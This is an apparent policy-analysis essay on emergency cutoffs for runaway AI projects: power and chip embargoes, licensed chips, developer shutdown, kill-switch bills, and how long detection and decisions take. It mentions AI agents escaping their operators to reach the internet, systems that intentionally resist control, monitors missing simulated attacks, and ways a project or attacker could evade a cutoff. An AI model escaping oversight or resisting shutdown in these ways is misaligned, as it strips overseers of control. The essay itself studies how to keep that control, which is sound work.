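The planners expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and they estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The slowdown formula for lost compute gives a rough check on that estimate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts America's share of the world's compute before the deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. If 1.5 percent of China's compute stayed hidden, it would be 0.12 percent of the world's total. OpenAI used about 6 percent of the world's total for research at the end of 2025, fifty times as much.

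By the formula, work on China's hidden chips would go about 21 times slower than at a lab of OpenAI's relative size, so a one-year takeoff would take two decades. America would have ten times as many hidden chips, so the same takeoff would take about three and a half years. The formula is based on a tenfold cut and is less reliable for a fiftyfold one, but the decade looks much safer as a limit on a Chinese secret project than on an American one.

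Plan A gives a Chinese secret project less than a 10 percent chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that China gains from slowing America down whether or not its secret project succeeds. This is a fair point about motives, but the agreement can survive the cheating if the secret project is too slow to matter.

### The compute that builds up behind the pause

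Forethought is mainly worried about known chips. Under Plan A, software progress largely stops around 2030 while the two countries keep building data centers. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

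The window shrinks by a simple rule. If compute grows k-fold during a pause, and research speed rises with compute to the power ε, then

new window = old window / k^ε

Forethought's figures imply an ε of about 0.7. Gan uses 0.5, which shortens the year to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. The shortest total delay for a power cutoff was 16 days, so in 2033 the cutoff would take effect in time on Gan's assumption and just too late on Forethought's. By 2040 it would be too late on both. The middle total, 4½ months, would be too late in both years on either assumption.

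Plan A's solution is to let each country destroy the other's data centers. The United States would build its new sites somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would use this power quickly enough. A government that attacked would lose its own data centers and much of its economy in return, so it might deliberate for a few days, which could be too long. Nuclear deterrence relies on fear of retaliation to stop countries from attacking, whereas Plan A needs them to attack despite that fear.

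Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answers these objections in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He wants the logs from every data center published as the work happens, so that rivals and outside experts can look for violations. If auditors came once a month, a company could start an intelligence explosion as soon as they left, and one that took two weeks would be over before their next visit.

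Kokotajlo concedes more about whether governments would act. He accepts that they might not destroy their economies over a danger they consider unlikely, but argues that the world would still be better off because it would have had several slower years to prepare. That is a reason to prefer Plan A to doing nothing, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop a two-week intelligence explosion.

Gan's model gives some support for a long pause. In Gan's main example, compute grows about ninefold before cooperation ends. From 2034, Plan A limits growth to between 0.1 and 0.3 powers of ten a year, so ninefold growth would take about 3 to 9.5 years. At the middle rate it would take almost 5 years, about as long as Plan A's pause.

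But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, which Gan finds shortens the window. By 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, up from a tenth, and every lab could read the same algorithms. In Gan's model, a follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, too fast for an agreement to work even on the first day. If the two sides are equal in both respects, an agreement works only if a cheater would need a lead of at least about seven months to win.

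Forethought's alternative is to stop building data centers and chip factories and let software advance slowly. A freeze on chips would keep the window in Gan's model at its original length, so limits on new chips may help more during a pause than in an emergency. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks heavy limits on compute might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo calls the software route a very reasonable alternative. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and pushing software harder may produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

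### Detection can get harder too

The calculations so far treat the detection delay as fixed while AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) drops that assumption for secret bomb programs. It uses one index to track technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and another to track those that help others find it. When the first index gets far enough ahead of the second, states become more likely to try to build one.

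The model gives the hiding side a doubling time of 36, 25 or seven months and lets its growth level off eventually. The seven-month figure comes from the pace of frontier AI in 2025, and no similar measurement exists for hiding AI research. The three-month middle estimate for detection comes mostly from AI agents that made little effort to hide from their operators, so it could be too short for better agents. It could also be too long if monitoring with AI improves.

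### Which assumption matters most

The table shows which assumptions most affect the outcome. It starts from the accelerating case with a four-month first doubling, doublings that each take 10 percent less time than the last, and a 32-fold limit, which gives a window of 16 months. It then changes one assumption at a time and compares the time to spare at the two ends of that assumption's range.

| Assumption | Range | Change in months to spare |
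|---|---|---|
| Time for suppliers to join, home government opposed | 3 weeks to 23 months | 22 |
| First doubling time | 2 to 7 months | 20 |
| Growth a cutoff can tolerate | 4-fold to 1,024-fold | 18 |
| Detection delay | 2 weeks to 12 months | 12 |
| How much shorter each doubling gets | 30 percent to none | 9 |
| Decision delay | 1 day to 6 months | 6 |
| Run-down time for chips | 6 weeks to 6 months | 4½ |
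| Time for suppliers to join, home government in favor | 1 day to 2 months | 2 |
| Run-down time for electricity | none to 3 weeks | under 1 |

For a cutoff led by foreign governments, the diplomacy matters as much as the speed of AI progress. If the home government gives the order, the two largest entries are the doubling time and the growth limit, which it doesn't control. The largest entry it can affect is the detection delay. The range for the growth limit is close to arbitrary, while the other ranges rest on at least a few cases.

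Gan's sensitivity test is compatible with this result, although the length of takeoff has little effect in it. Doubling that length from 18 to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, while doubling the speed of compute growth brings it forward to month 10.9. Takeoff length hardly matters in Gan's pause because the leader's takeoff is on hold, and Gan also refits the follower so that it still needs 12 months to catch up. An emergency cutoff has to reach a project in the middle of its takeoff, so the speed of takeoff matters much more.

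People who expect a slow takeoff have a decent case that a cutoff would arrive in time. Davidson's central estimate for takeoff was about three years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. Even the long estimate of the total delay for a chip cutoff by the home government fits within three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* warns, however, that continuous growth can still be dangerously steep, like the slopes of Mount Everest.

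Those who expect a fast takeoff can point to the last row of the comparison table, where the whole process ends within 3.3 months no matter how many doublings it contains. In that case, the middle power cutoff would come too late. If governments halved the time they take to notice, decide and coordinate, the cutoff would take effect in about 2.3 months, two weeks before the project had grown 32-fold. A chip embargo would still be too late.

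Published forecasts don't show which group is right. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's model, which gives medians of 9 to 18 months for the time from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The middle estimate of the total delay for a foreign-led chip cutoff, 13 months, falls within the range of medians. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so better data may not end the disagreement soon.

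The speed of takeoff also affects how much a cutoff does. Kokotajlo points out that if compute limits AI progress, takeoff will be slow and easier for governments to control. If a secret project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest labs could do it in a few months. By the same logic, a supply cutoff has more time to work, and more effect, if takeoff depends on chips. The practical gap between the estimates at the two ends of the table is therefore larger than the difference in months.

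## Can a cutoff be prepared in advance so that it acts faster?

In the middle estimate, a chip cutoff led by foreign governments takes 13 months, seven of which go to deciding and coordinating. Governments could do much of that work before a crisis by agreeing on the trigger, the order and the suppliers' duties. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, and the UN Security Council did something similar with its sanctions on Iran.

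### Switches that already work

After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted rules that halt all trading when prices fall too far in one day. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it for another 15, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. On March 9, 2020, as COVID spread, the index fell 7 percent about four minutes after the opening, and trading stopped without an official having to decide. Trading halted this way three more times in the next nine days.

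Automatic load shedding protects power grids when demand exceeds supply. The grid's frequency drops, and relays at substations cut off some customers in well under a second so that the rest keep their power. Texas came close to needing its relays on February 15, 2021, after a freeze had shut down many power plants. The relays were set to act at 59.3 hertz, and the frequency fell to 59.302. Operators ordered blackouts by hand, but the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After about nine minutes below that level, more plants would have disconnected to protect themselves, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

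When a reading such as pressure or reactor power leaves its safe range, a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, or scram, pushes control rods into the core within about four seconds. The reactors running at Fukushima in March 2011 shut down this way when the earthquake struck. But fuel keeps giving off heat after a scram, and three cores melted because the tsunami disabled the cooling. Stopping an AI project's computers could also leave a danger in place, because its trained models would remain intact.

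The Iranian case was slower but closer to a supply cutoff, because it involved many governments. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions in 2015, it included a "snapback" clause. Any state still in the nuclear deal with Iran could complain of a serious breach. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, they returned. A veto can normally block sanctions, but here it could only block that resolution, which would bring the sanctions back.

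France, Germany and Britain complained on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on September 19, and a week later a proposal by Russia and China to postpone the sanctions for six months got only four votes. The sanctions returned on September 27.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Who decides at the time | Time from trigger to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halt | 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 | nobody | seconds |
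| Automatic load shedding | grid frequency below a set level | nobody | under a second |
| Reactor scram | a reading outside its safe range | nobody, though operators can also order one | about 4 seconds |
| UN snapback | a complaint by one state | the state that complains | 30 days |

Snapback removed most of the coordination delay but did not shorten the decision delay. Iran first exceeded the deal's enrichment limits in July 2019, and the three European governments waited six years to invoke the clause, until seven weeks before it was due to expire. Russia and China still held out, calling the return of the sanctions invalid.

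An AI treaty with the same clause would get around the American and Chinese vetoes if both countries had accepted it beforehand, as Russia and China did in 2015. But a project that could buy chips at twice its normal rate during the 30-day notice period would gain an extra month of stock.

### A power switch in Texas

Texas already requires some data centers to accept a cutoff as a condition of getting electricity. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the grid after 2025. They must have equipment that lets the utility curtail their power during shortages severe enough to force it to cut off customers. The law also allows the grid operator to tell some large users to run on their own generators in an emergency.

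This removes several small delays, because the equipment is in place, the customer has agreed to the rule and the operator knows whom to call. However, the law applies to power shortages, not to dangerous computing. Cutting grid power also wouldn't immediately stop a site with backup power, or affect one that never joined the grid. Legislators could add a second legal ground for using the same equipment, which would be much quicker in a crisis than starting from nothing.

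### Chips that stop without a license

A cutoff could be built into the chips themselves. In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios.

In a typical design, the chip holds its own secret key, a meter, and the information needed to verify the license issuer's digital signature. When its allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, which the data center's owner sends to the issuer with the chip's identity. If the issuer approves, it signs a message containing the same number and a new allowance, for example 30 days. The chip checks the signature and the number, then resets its meter. If no valid message arrives before the meter reaches zero, the chip stops. The owner can't reuse an old license, because the chip generates a new number each time. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, since the owner can carry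 the messages to it.

Suppose a license lasts P days and owners renew it every r days. When the issuer stops signing, each chip has between

P − r and P days left

so the license period sets the longest delay. With 30-day licenses renewed weekly, chips would stop after 23 to 30 days. At a four-month doubling time, a project grows by at most 19 percent in that time. Yearly licenses would let it grow eightfold.

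Short licenses are riskier for everyone else. The 23 spare days let data centers keep running if the issuer's computers fail. If licenses lasted one day, a day-long failure would stop every licensed chip.

Licensing would shorten the run-down time and make installed chips depend on regular deliveries of new licenses, as a power plant depends on fuel. Foreign governments could then stop chips in a country whose government was protecting the project, where they couldn't cut the power. Smuggled chips would stop too.

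Most of this has not been built. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, according to Axios. The attacker would own the chip and could take it apart in a laboratory. Nvidia's experience with a much simpler restriction is discouraging. In February 2021, it released a graphics card that halved its speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within a month, Nvidia had accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had broken similar limits on other cards. Nvidia was only trying to keep cards available for gamers, so it had less reason to invest in security than a government would.

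The Indian Express (2026) reports that redesigning chips could take years. After that, the project would still own its older, unlicensed ones. If its fleet doubles every six months and it retires nothing, the licensed share after t months is

1 − 2^(−t/6)

Coverage would reach 75 percent of the fleet a year after the redesign and 90 percent after 20 months. If the redesign took two years, reaching 90 percent would take about three years and eight months in total. Even then, a cutoff would slow research only about 3.5-fold at a project that turned away its customers, the same as cutting power to nine-tenths of its chips. Chinese chips would remain outside the system unless Beijing joined.

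### Shutdown by the developer

AI companies can stop their own models faster than any government can. Axios reports that since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has given its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Most of the benefit would come from better alerts, because full automation would save at most those 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI had taken 55 days to understand that its agents had reached the internet.

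Anthropic's tests show that alerts still have to improve a lot. Its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 describes 40 attacks simulated for the test, each of which the company's monitoring system examined ten times. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. It must have caught the other 12 between one and nine times each, so its average success rate was between 23 and 47 percent. An automatic switch connected to it would have missed more than half of these attacks on average.

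Businesses that use AI agents are less prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a tool that can halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials an agent would need to continue.

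A developer's switch removes almost all the delay after detection, but only if the developer wants to stop, and a supply cutoff would matter most when the developer doesn't.

### Laws that would let officials give the order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the US government a standing power over companies that don't want to stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users and report serious incidents within 15 days.

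The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, about 16 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue last May. A determined company might pay that rather than comply, though the government could also take it to court.

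These powers could cut the decision delay from months to days where officials would otherwise need a new law. But they apply only after an incident, and the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The requirement that the company offer the system to others would be harder to get around. The bill would therefore miss the models most likely to speed up a lab's own research before their release.

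On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. The first rules would be due 90 days after it became law.

The AI Emergency Button Act is no further along. According to ITPro, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one bill of that name on September 16, and Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced another in the House eight days later. Kean presented his as a way to keep humans in control of complex AI systems.

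California has produced the most detailed plan. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving officials and outside experts until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, though the order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. In 2024, he had vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. The order also covered independent inspectors inside the labs and regular checks that the switch still works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

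The recommendations came out on time. They would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

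Unlike the federal bill, California's plan would allow officials to act on a warning, before any harm occurs. It would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This cap comes closer than any other current proposal to addressing the danger most likely to require an emergency cutoff.

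None of this is law yet. California legislators could begin introducing bills on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Congress might also override the state. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

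### Who holds the switch

An order works only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from chips and buildings to software and networks. The party with technical control at a given level may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner. An intervention at each level can also be narrow or broad. The table lists their examples for networks and data centers alongside the equivalent choices for models and licensed chips.

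| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the developer | cancel one user's access | stop the model everywhere |
| Network | internet and cloud companies | block one address | disconnect many addresses |
| Data center | the operator, or the utility for grid power | disconnect one chip | cut power to the building |
| Licensed chip | whoever signs the licenses | refuse one chip | refuse every chip a project owns |

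The right level depends on the incident. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge could require several switches held by different companies. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them and how to check that it worked.

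Officials can answer most of these questions ahead of time for a known project. They could list breakers and fuel suppliers, name a contact at each cloud provider and chip supplier, and rehearse the order. Coordinating a cutoff by the home government might then take a day or two instead of the two weeks allowed.

### Why automation doesn't find the danger sooner

The effect of preparation is easiest to see in the slowest case, a chip cutoff that the home government opposes. In the next table, a snapback clause replaces six months of diplomacy with a one-month procedure. Thirty-day licenses then cut the run-down time from three months to one, and an automatic trigger removes the time for deciding and for the snapback procedure. The last row assumes that every step after detection takes no time.

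| Preparation | Detection | Decision | Coordination | Run-down | Total in months | Growth if capabilities double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 9.5× |
| Snapback clause | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4× |
| Snapback clause and 30-day licenses | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.8× |
| 30-day licenses with an automatic trigger | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2× |
| Everything except detection is instant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.7× |

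If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the window is 11 months. The snapback clause alone would then make the cutoff take effect three months before the window closes instead of two months after. If the first doubling takes only one month, even the cutoff in the last row would come too late.

Detection still takes three months because an automatic trigger can only react to a measurement. A relay measures the grid's frequency many times a second, and that frequency directly indicates the danger. No comparable measurement exists for how close an AI project is to escaping outside control. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become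 more powerful.

Automation can even make detection slower. Suppose the best model's score on an index like Epoch's normally varies by about two points around its trend. If the rate of progress then doubles, scores rise above the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. An analyst who only wants to know when to look more closely can accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each monthly reading. The analyst must then wait for a gap of 3.3 points, which takes 2.8 months.

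A trigger that shuts down a company automatically needs a stricter limit on false alarms. To keep the chance of a false shutdown over ten years to 10 percent, each monthly reading can have only about a 0.09 percent chance of a false alarm. The gap then has to reach 6.3 points before the trigger acts, which takes 5.4 months. The trigger saves the month a government would need to decide, but it acts more than two and a half months after the analyst noticed something.

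Better measurements would help more than a faster cutoff. Several of California's recommendations would provide them, although the shutdown power got most of the attention. Labs would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Independent auditors would assess models throughout training, and they might be more candid if the state assigned them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

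### Objections to an automatic switch

*False alarms.* Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, warns in ITPro that businesses could lose essential processes overnight if officials triggered a shutdown too aggressively. This is a strong objection to automatically switching off a popular model, but a weaker one to pausing research. If a trigger stopped only a lab's experiments and training for three days, customers would notice little, and a project that doubles every four months would end up about 2 percent smaller than planned. After the three days, officials would have to confirm the pause or let it end.

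Engineers can also reduce false alarms with practice. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. But that improvement took nearly two decades and many harmless shutdowns, and engineers have barely begun to gain such experience with AI triggers.

Preparing everyone else for a shutdown also reduces the harm a false alarm would do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that officials will be readier to order drastic measures if they know the damage will be manageable. If a needless shutdown would do as much harm as a month's delay, the waiting rule from the decision section has leaders act at a probability of one in two. If backup systems halve the harm from the shutdown, that threshold falls to one in three.

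A government that can stop an AI company in an emergency can also threaten a company it dislikes. The June order to Anthropic showed how little explanation officials may give. California's plan is safer from such abuse than the federal bill, because a court could suspend an order quickly. Licensed chips would make abuse more serious, because whoever signed the licenses could switch off data centers in other countries. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about supposed back doors in its H20 chips, and the company publicly denied building any kill switches. Foreign customers might prefer slower chips that nobody else could turn off, and each customer that chose them would weaken the system.

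Governments could share the power by requiring several signatures. If five countries hold keys and all five must sign each license, one refusal stops the chips. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals. Suppose each country has a 2 percent chance per year of refusing for bad reasons, and a 70 percent chance of refusing when there is a real danger:

| Rule | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of a shutdown when the danger is real |
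|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | 10 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Any three can sign | under 0.01 percent | 84 percent |

The three-signature rule looks much better, but the calculation assumes that the countries decide independently. Allies of the project's home government would probably vote together, which would lower the 84 percent.

Critics quoted by The Indian Express worry that hackers could take over a kill switch and turn systems off themselves. License-based chips offer some protection, because under the 30-day scheme an attacker who disrupted the issuer's computers would have to keep them down for more than three weeks to shut the chips off. Stealing the signing key would be far worse, because the thief could keep a banned project running indefinitely. Splitting the key among several countries would make the theft harder. Simple switches at the developer or the data center are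 easier to protect but easier for the owner to ignore.

A trigger set in advance can miss the danger it was meant to catch. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading was not halted across the market, because the rules then required a 10 percent fall and the Dow Jones index fell just over 9 percent. Regulators later lowered the limit and added halts for single stocks. An AI trigger may fail just as narrowly, without a second chance to adjust it. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centers, and officials would have to find every copy before they could shut it down. This is a serious problem for stopping an escaped agent, but less so for slowing a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

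Gruetzemacher would use automatic breakers only for accidents, such as AI agents competing for resources faster than people can intervene, because breaking the link between the agents ends the accident. A system that intentionally resists control will adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps that officials escalate and keep in place. A company or state under embargo also adapts, so automatic triggers would suit a short first pause better than the long cutoff that might have to follow.

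The target can also react before the cutoff is triggered. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the market closed, and the rule ended trading early on two of its first four days. An AI project that knew the threshold for a chip cutoff would have the same reason to buy chips early. Governments could keep the threshold secret, but then the project couldn't try to stay below it.

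*Political pressure to override.* Chinese regulators suspended the stock-market rule after those four days. In the United States, a 1985 law ordered automatic spending cuts whenever the federal deficit exceeded yearly targets, but Congress relaxed the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. Leaders facing the loss of a trillion-dollar AI industry would be under much more pressure to override a cutoff, and AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

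Snapback survived such pressure because the sanctions would return by default. Russia and China had to win a vote to stop them, and they lost. Licensed chips would also stop by default, but the signers would face the pressure again at every renewal. To keep a project stopped for a year, they would have to refuse about 50 weekly requests, and signing once would restart its chips for 30 days.
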